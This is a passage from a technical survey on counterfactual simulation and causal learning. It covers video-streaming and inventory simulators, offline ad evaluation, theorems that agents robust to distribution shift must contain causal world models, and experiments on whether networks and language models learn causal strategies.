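Alomar and colleagues used data from more than 230,000 sessions on slow connections, recorded between July 2020 and June 2021. They left out one algorithm, trained on the other four, and predicted how often the missing algorithm's videos would stall. They repeated this for three algorithms, called BBA, BOLA1 and BOLA2:

| Simulator | Error in the predicted stall rate |
|---|---|
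| CausalSim | 2–28% |
| Replayed throughput with the known equation for the buffer | 49–68% |
| Replayed throughput with a neural network trained on the recordings | 29–187% |

They also compared the predicted and actual distributions of buffer levels. CausalSim's average error was 53% lower than the known-equation simulator's and 61% lower than the neural network's. But in about 30% of cases the neural network did slightly better than CausalSim. The recorded algorithm and the new one made similar choices in these cases, so replaying the throughput introduced little bias. CausalSim also ranked BOLA1 and BOLA2 in the wrong order, though their results were close.

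The live test began with a disagreement between simulators. BOLA1 had stalled 82% more than BBA, and Alomar and colleagues suspected that its two parameters were badly chosen. They simulated over 150 versions of the two algorithms in two days. CausalSim predicted that a retuned BOLA1 would stall less than BBA, while the standard simulator predicted that every version of BOLA1 would stall more. They then ran one retuned version on Puffer:

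| Version of BOLA1 | Stall rate (BBA = 1) |
|---|---|
| Original, recorded | 1.82 |
| Retuned, predicted by the standard simulator | 1.34 |
| Retuned, predicted by CausalSim | 0.63 |
| Retuned, measured live | 0.70 |

CausalSim predicted that BBA would stall 58% more than the retuned version, and in the live test it stalled 43% more. The researchers had also planned to compare the predicted stall rate and picture quality directly with the live results, but decided against it because BBA's own picture quality had changed since the earlier experiment, which showed that the users or their networks were now different. The predicted difference between the two algorithms was still roughly right under the new conditions, which is some evidence of robustness to a distribution shift. However, this evidence comes from a single live test, and the retuned algorithm differed from one in the training data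 only in its two parameters.

### What happens without random assignment

*Veritas* (2022) makes similar counterfactual predictions about video streaming without a randomised trial. Alomar and colleagues point out that it needs the relationship between throughput, the choice and the hidden condition to be specified in advance, whereas CausalSim learns this relationship from data. Engineers can therefore replace some of the random assignment with knowledge of the system, if that knowledge is accurate.

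Amazon's inventory simulator relies on this kind of knowledge. It replays past demand, prices and delivery times, changes the orders, and calculates stock as the previous stock plus arrivals minus sales. Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts*, used it to forecast how many goods would arrive at warehouses under a new ordering policy. They trained one forecaster on simulations of the new policy and an identical one on real records from earlier policies. They compared both sets of forecasts with what happened in two past deployments, one with about 20,000 products and one with about 100,000.

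The forecaster trained on simulations had an error 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points lower in the first deployment and 12.5 to 18.7 points lower in the second. The first difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the errors. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second difference was larger because the new policy differed more from the old ones, which would make the old records less useful.

The simulator was much less accurate for individual products. Its simulated orders explained only 24% of the variation in real orders, compared with 92% for sales. Useful forecasts of the total evidently don't require accurate simulations of each product, perhaps because many errors cancel out.

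The simulator also assumes that orders don't affect demand. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (2025) points out that local stock affects delivery dates, and uses a model to correct past demand for this. If customers buy less when delivery is slow, replaying their past purchases introduces the same kind of bias as replaying throughput.

### When forecasts were too optimistic

Gilotte, Aouali and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Contextual Bandit with Counterfactual Sample Identification*, compared reweighted forecasts with live results at the advertising company Criteo. The system chose a layout for each banner ad, and 5% of its choices were uniformly random. The existing model predicted clicks from the layout and information about the user and the page. The new method instead learned to distinguish the layout that had led to a click from another that the old system might have chosen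 in the same situation. These are the numbers of clicks as a percentage of the existing model's:

| Model | Reweighted forecast | Live result |
|---|---|---|
| Existing method, fewer inputs | 94 | 92–95 |
| New method, fewer inputs | 99 | 98–99 |
| New method, all inputs | 101.5 | 100.4–100.5 |
| Existing method, data from 25% of users | 99.5 | 99.5–99.7 |
| New method, data from 25% of users | 100.4 | 100.0–100.2 |

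The forecasts ranked all the models correctly, and three of the five agreed with the live results. But the other two were too optimistic, and the best model achieved only about a third of its predicted gain. Forecasts like these are useful for deciding which models to test live, but less reliable for predicting small gains.

Gilotte and colleagues also trained a policy to maximise the reweighted estimate directly. It clearly beat the existing model on held-out records, but its live results did not match that forecast. They suspect that one banner slightly affects how a user responds to the next, which the estimator ignores. They don't know why this would harm one training method more than the others.

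Reweighting can also make live tests more efficient. *Exploiting Similarities in A/B Testing with Off-Policy Estimation* (2025) uses it to compare two policies more precisely in a randomised test when the policies are similar.

### People and networks that adapt

The Bing estimates depend on one page not affecting the next, which Bottou and colleagues call the *isolation assumption*. They know it is false over longer periods. A lower reserve price puts more ads above the results, which may bring more clicks today but lead people to ignore ads later. Advertisers may also change their bids when prices change. These reactions can take weeks to appear.

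The live check could not detect such reactions because the researchers assigned pages to the two groups without regard to who was searching. The same person could see pages from both groups, and advertisers were bidding for both at once. The check therefore confirmed the forecast of what would happen *if nobody adapted*. Assigning users instead of pages to groups would show how users adapt over time, but each auction involves several advertisers, and Bottou and colleagues think one experiment probably cannot separate both users and advertisers.

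They propose a way to predict how advertisers would respond to a small change:

1. Use random variation in the scores to estimate how an advertiser's clicks and costs would change with a slightly higher bid.
2. Assume that the advertiser has already chosen the best bid. An extra click is then worth exactly what it costs. For example, if a slightly higher bid would bring 10 more clicks for 20 dollars, each click is worth 2 dollars to the advertiser.
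3. Calculate how the best bids would change after a small change in the system, and add the effect of the new bids to the forecast.

This method covers only small changes and advertisers with enough data. It leaves out companies that might start bidding after the change. Bottou and colleagues suggest treating users' reactions in a similar way, but they say nobody has yet carried out the full programme.

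Networks can also adapt to a user's past behaviour. *CellTwin* (2026) describes a video player that shared a live 5G connection with a more aggressive data transfer. In a replay of recorded network conditions, the player kept choosing 4K video. On the real network, it chose much lower quality and so requested little data, which led the base station to keep favouring the other transfer. CausalSim allows a choice to affect the current throughput, but it assumes that earlier choices don't change the hidden condition, and a network that adapts in this way violates that assumption.

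A similar problem could arise if a successful algorithm spread to most users. In Puffer's trial, the competing traffic on a link did not depend on which algorithm a session received. If everyone on a busy link switched to the new algorithm, much of the competing traffic would come from sessions using it, and the old recordings would no longer match conditions on the link.

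## The theorem that an agent robust to enough changes must have learned a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that a demanding kind of robustness requires causal knowledge. If an agent does well under a large enough set of changes, its behaviour contains all the information needed to reconstruct a causal model of its environment. In most of the cases so far, researchers supplied the causal knowledge themselves by drawing a graph, choosing inputs or randomising decisions. Ordinary training often did as well without it, which suggested that more data or a larger network might replace causal knowledge.

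### What the theorems state

The environment is a set of variables, each with finitely many values, that influence one another according to a causal graph G with probabilities P. The set includes every common cause, but the agent may observe only some of the variables. The agent makes one decision D and receives a utility U, which depends on the decision and on some of the variables. The theorems use three definitions:

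- A *local intervention* changes a variable by a rule that depends only on the variable's own value, written do(V = f(v)). Examples are setting it to 1, adding 3 to it, or swapping 0 and 1. A *mixture* chooses among several local interventions at random.
- A task is *unmediated* if the decision doesn't influence any variable that in turn affects the utility. Classifying a photograph is unmediated because the chosen label doesn't change what is in the picture. Driving a car is not.
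- A task has *domain dependence* if the best policy depends on the probabilities in the environment. Otherwise, one policy could be best everywhere, and the agent would not need to know anything about its environment.

Let π_σ be the agent's policy under a shift σ and π\*_σ the best policy under that shift. The agent's regret is at most δ if

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π\*_σ] − δ for every mixture σ of local interventions.

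For unmediated tasks with domain dependence, Richens and Everitt prove the following:

1. If δ = 0, the policies π_σ determine G and P for all the variables upstream of the utility.
2. If δ is small, the policies determine an approximate model. The errors in its probabilities grow at most in proportion to δ. Its graph contains no false arrows but may omit weak ones.
3. Conversely, a causal model whose probabilities are off by at most a small ε is enough to find policies whose regret grows in proportion to ε. This holds for any utility that depends on the variables in the model.

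The first two results hold for "almost all" environments, meaning the exceptions would have probability zero if the environment's parameters were drawn at random. In one exception, U = D + Y and X affects only the variance of Y. Changing X then never alters expected utility, so the agent has no reason to learn how X affects Y.

### Reading probabilities from bets

Suppose an agent bets on whether X is 0 or 1 and earns one point if it is right. We don't know p, the probability that X = 1. We tell the agent that someone will force X to 1 with probability q and otherwise leave it alone. The probability that X = 1 is then q + (1 − q)p, and the best bet switches from 0 to 1 when this reaches 0.5, which happens at

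q = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p).

If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2. (If p is above 0.5, we force X to 0 instead.)

The same bets can reveal the causes of X. Suppose Z may influence X, and we repeat the test while also setting Z:

| What we do to Z | The agent switches at q = | Implied probability that X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Set it to 0 | 0.444 | 0.1 |
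| Set it to 1 | 0.286 | 0.3 |

Setting Z changes the switching point, so Z influences X. The probability when Z is left alone is halfway between the probabilities when Z is set to 0 and to 1, so Z must equal 1 half the time. We can therefore infer both Z's effect on X and Z's distribution from the agent's bets on X alone. The general proof works backwards in the same way, from the utility to its causes, then to their causes, and so on.

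Passive records of X and Z could not have shown the direction of the arrow. If X influenced Z instead, setting Z would leave the switching point at 0.375. An agent with the arrow backwards would sometimes bet wrongly, but in these tests it would lose at most 0.125 points per bet compared with the best policy. An agent allowed this much regret does not need to know the direction.

Regret also makes our estimates of the probabilities less precise. With Z left alone and a regret of up to 0.05 points per bet, the agent could switch anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406, so we would learn only that p is between 0.16 and 0.24. With a regret of up to 0.01, the range for p narrows to between 0.19 and 0.21.

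Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two possible decisions and two hidden binary variables, one influencing the other. They simulated an imperfect agent that chose at random whenever the worse decision was still within the regret bound. When the bound was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift, the procedure found the right direction of influence in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The procedure therefore tolerates a fair amount of regret, at least with two variables, but they did not test it on a trained agent or a larger graph.

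### A higher standard than invariance

The theorems measure an agent's regret against the best policy for *each* shift, while most methods in the earlier sections look for one predictor that never does too badly. The causal predictor in the first section's three-variable example is invariant, but it has high regret when the link between Y and its effect X2 reverses, because its error is then twice the lowest possible. An agent with low regret would have to reverse its use of X2, which requires knowing how X2 depends on Y, so the theorems don't support the rule "use only causes".

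The agent can adjust in this way because it is told which shift has occurred. Richens and Everitt point out that this makes the task easier. An agent that has to work out the shift for itself needs at least as much knowledge, so telling the agent the shift doesn't weaken the result.

The set of shifts is also very large, since it includes interventions on every variable upstream of the utility, even hidden ones. Robustness to a smaller set may require almost no causal knowledge. In the betting example, if q never exceeds 0.25, always betting on 0 is optimal whatever anyone does to Z. An agent that does this could know nothing about Z, and its behaviour would show only that the probability of X = 1 is never above one third. Similarly, a model that predicts income well in New England after training on other regions has handled only one shift, so the theorems don't imply that it contains a causal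 model. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a moderate set of shifts still requires partial causal knowledge, but they don't prove it.

### What "has learned" means

In the theorems, an agent has learned a causal model if someone could compute the model from the agent's policies. Suppose engineers trained a separate policy by trial and error under each shift and stored the policies in a table. If every policy were optimal, the table would determine the causal graph, even though it contains no explicit graph and the engineers never used a causal method. The theorems therefore don't show that anyone needs to train with causal methods, or that an agent reasons with the recovered model.

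To recover the model, an analyst must also know the utility function and the list of variables, and must be able to find out what the agent would do under each intervention. These requirements are realistic for a simulated bet but would be much harder to meet for a network whose designers don't know which variables matter.

The theorems limit what any training method can achieve with a given set of data. If a classifier has to perform well under every shift in its inputs and labels, its training data must determine whether the labels influence the inputs or the reverse. Passively collected data from one environment generally can't do this without further assumptions, and a larger network would not help. Unlabelled data from new environments might help, because a change in the frequency of the labels alters the inputs only if the labels influence them. This limit applies even to methods that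 use no causal graph, whereas the earlier results on transportability start from one.

I think the conclusion is partly built into the definition of robustness, because a causal model predicts the effects of interventions and the theorems assume an agent that responds well to all of them. This makes the general conclusion less surprising. But we observe only the agent's decisions, and it is not obvious that these determine how hidden variables influence one another.

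### When actions change the environment

A robot that moves a box changes the conditions that determine its success, so its task is mediated and the original theorems don't cover it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents*, extend the first theorem to such tasks. In their example, the decision D influences X, X may influence Y, and the agent earns a point if D equals Y. (They write the utility as "D AND Y", but their calculation rewards a match.)

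The analyst sets X directly, which cuts the decision's influence on it, and then looks for the switching point as before. With X set to 0, the agent switches when the probability of forcing Y to 1 reaches 2/7, so the probability that Y = 1 when Y is not forced is 0.3. With X set to 1, the same method gives 0.9, so X influences Y.

Because the analyst overrides X, this procedure can't show how the decision influences X. Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that the analyst already knows which variables the decision directly affects, and their algorithm doesn't recover the probabilities for those variables. For a robot, those variables would include the immediate results of its movements. This version of the proof requires an optimal agent. Their later conference paper, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), also applies the approach to series of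 decisions in which the agent sees only part of the environment.

*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) considers the converse problem, in which the agent has a causal model but doesn't know which shift has occurred. The agent assigns a probability to each combination of a state and a possible shift, and uses these probabilities to plan. The paper proves that a standard family of planning methods still works in this setting.

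### Many goals in an unchanging world

An agent may also need to pursue new goals while its environment stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for this case. They assume a finite environment that the agent observes fully, with fixed probabilities P of moving from one state to another after each action. A goal can consist of up to n subgoals in sequence, or a choice between such sequences. If the agent's probability of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible, an analyst can estimate each P from its policy with an error of at most

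√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and an optimal agent, the error is at most 0.1 when n = 51 and 0.05 when n = 201. With the same P, an agent that succeeds half as often as possible has an error of at most 0.1 when n = 101. For a rare event with P = 0.01, an optimal agent with n = 51 could have an error of 0.02, twice the probability itself, so it may have learned little about such events.

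In the proof, we give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and observe which one it pursues. Suppose a push opens a stiff door with some unknown probability. We could ask a robot to push the door 100 times and open it either at most 20 times or more than 20 times, and have it first press one of two buttons to show which goal it is attempting. If we repeat this with numbers other than 20, the robot's choice will switch near the expected number of openings.

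An agent that cares only about the next state need not contain such a model. If an optimal one pushes a door rather than pulling it, we learn only that pushing is at least as likely to work. The chances of success could be 90% and 80%, or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind can have a policy that reveals nothing about the size of any single transition probability.

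They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer sequences of subgoals. The theorem may therefore hold under a weaker assumption, though the test environment was very small.

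However, this kind of world model is not enough to make an agent robust to distribution shift. Suppose two lamps always come on together when a robot presses a switch, because one lamp triggers the other. The robot can achieve any goal that involves the lamps without knowing which one is the trigger. But if someone disconnects one lamp, the robot needs to know which is the trigger to predict whether the other will still come on. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same environment.

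### Learning to experiment by imitation

The theorems don't explain how an agent could acquire causal knowledge. Pearl has argued that systems that only fit recorded data can't learn more than correlations. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply that recorded data can include experiments. A learner could learn a general strategy for experimenting from such records, then use it to discover causes that never appeared in them.

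They tested this with five variables, A to E, linked by a new random graph in each episode:

1. An expert intervenes on each variable in turn and observes the effects.
2. The expert receives a variable to maximise and chooses the best intervention.
3. A network learns to copy the expert's actions by behavioural cloning, without acting itself.
4. The trained network then acts in new episodes and conducts its own experiments.

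In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the test episodes, D was either the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence to E. The network still earned close to the highest possible reward. Simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or following correlations, matched the expert's choices much less closely than the network did. When the network could only observe and not intervene at test time, it did not generalise this way.

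In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five mattered. The network learned to test each of those five once and to ignore the rest, even for combinations it had never seen.

This success is consistent with the causal confusion of cloned driving policies, because the expert here demonstrated experiments on many different graphs and the network could see everything the expert used. The network also didn't need to store a model of each new environment, because it gathered the missing information by experimenting there. The agent in the theorems, by contrast, must respond well to a described shift without experimenting first.

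Explanations helped when the demonstrations were ambiguous. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to predict written explanations as well as actions. In one task, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards did not show which feature mattered. Later, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Networks trained on explanations about shape tended to choose the object with the unique shape.

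They also tested Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. Its prompt contained four examples of experiments in which the relevant feature was one such as colour or shape. The model could then handle a case in which texture was relevant, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

All of these environments were small, and the designers chose the variables and possible actions. In the first experiments, the expert was optimal. Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also learn from their own actions to develop more robust strategies.

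### Newer tests of networks and language models

Later studies agree that networks can acquire some causal abilities from prediction alone, but disagree about how far these extend. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) reports that language models can answer counterfactual questions using examples in the prompt, and that varied training data and deeper networks help. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) trained 45 networks with 4,051 parameters each to predict the next item in a sequence. Their predictions reflected the dependencies implied by the true causal graph. But several graphs can imply the same dependencies, as with X and Z above.

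*CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) finds that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, don't learn to base their predictions only on causally relevant words or symbols. In an artificial world, this made them fail outside the training distribution. More data and larger models didn't solve the problem, but a modified training method did. Accurate predictions on familiar sequences are therefore weak evidence that a network has the causal knowledge to handle a distribution shift.

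Experiments in which an agent has to choose what to try test this more directly. In the "blicket" task from child psychology, a machine turns on when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) reviews earlier results in which agents trained on this task, by reinforcement learning or imitation, learned the causal structures they had seen but failed on new ones. This contrasts with the cloned networks of Lampinen and colleagues, perhaps because the expert those networks imitated always demonstrated a complete set of experiments. In a 2025 study, agents built on language models reliably found the rule when any one blicket was enough to start the machine, but not when it took a combination. Adults have a similar bias, while young children explore more evenly.

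In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents have a limited budget for observations and interventions, and must find the direct causes of an outcome. In 3,802 episodes with 13 models, almost all failures came from collecting poor evidence, and very few from misreading it. With a larger budget and better tools, the agents tested more candidates, but they still did not hold the others fixed while testing one. For example, if an agent changes a patient's drug dose and diet together, it can't tell which change caused a recovery. The cloned networks avoided this mistake in their small environments because the expert they copied changed one variable at a time.
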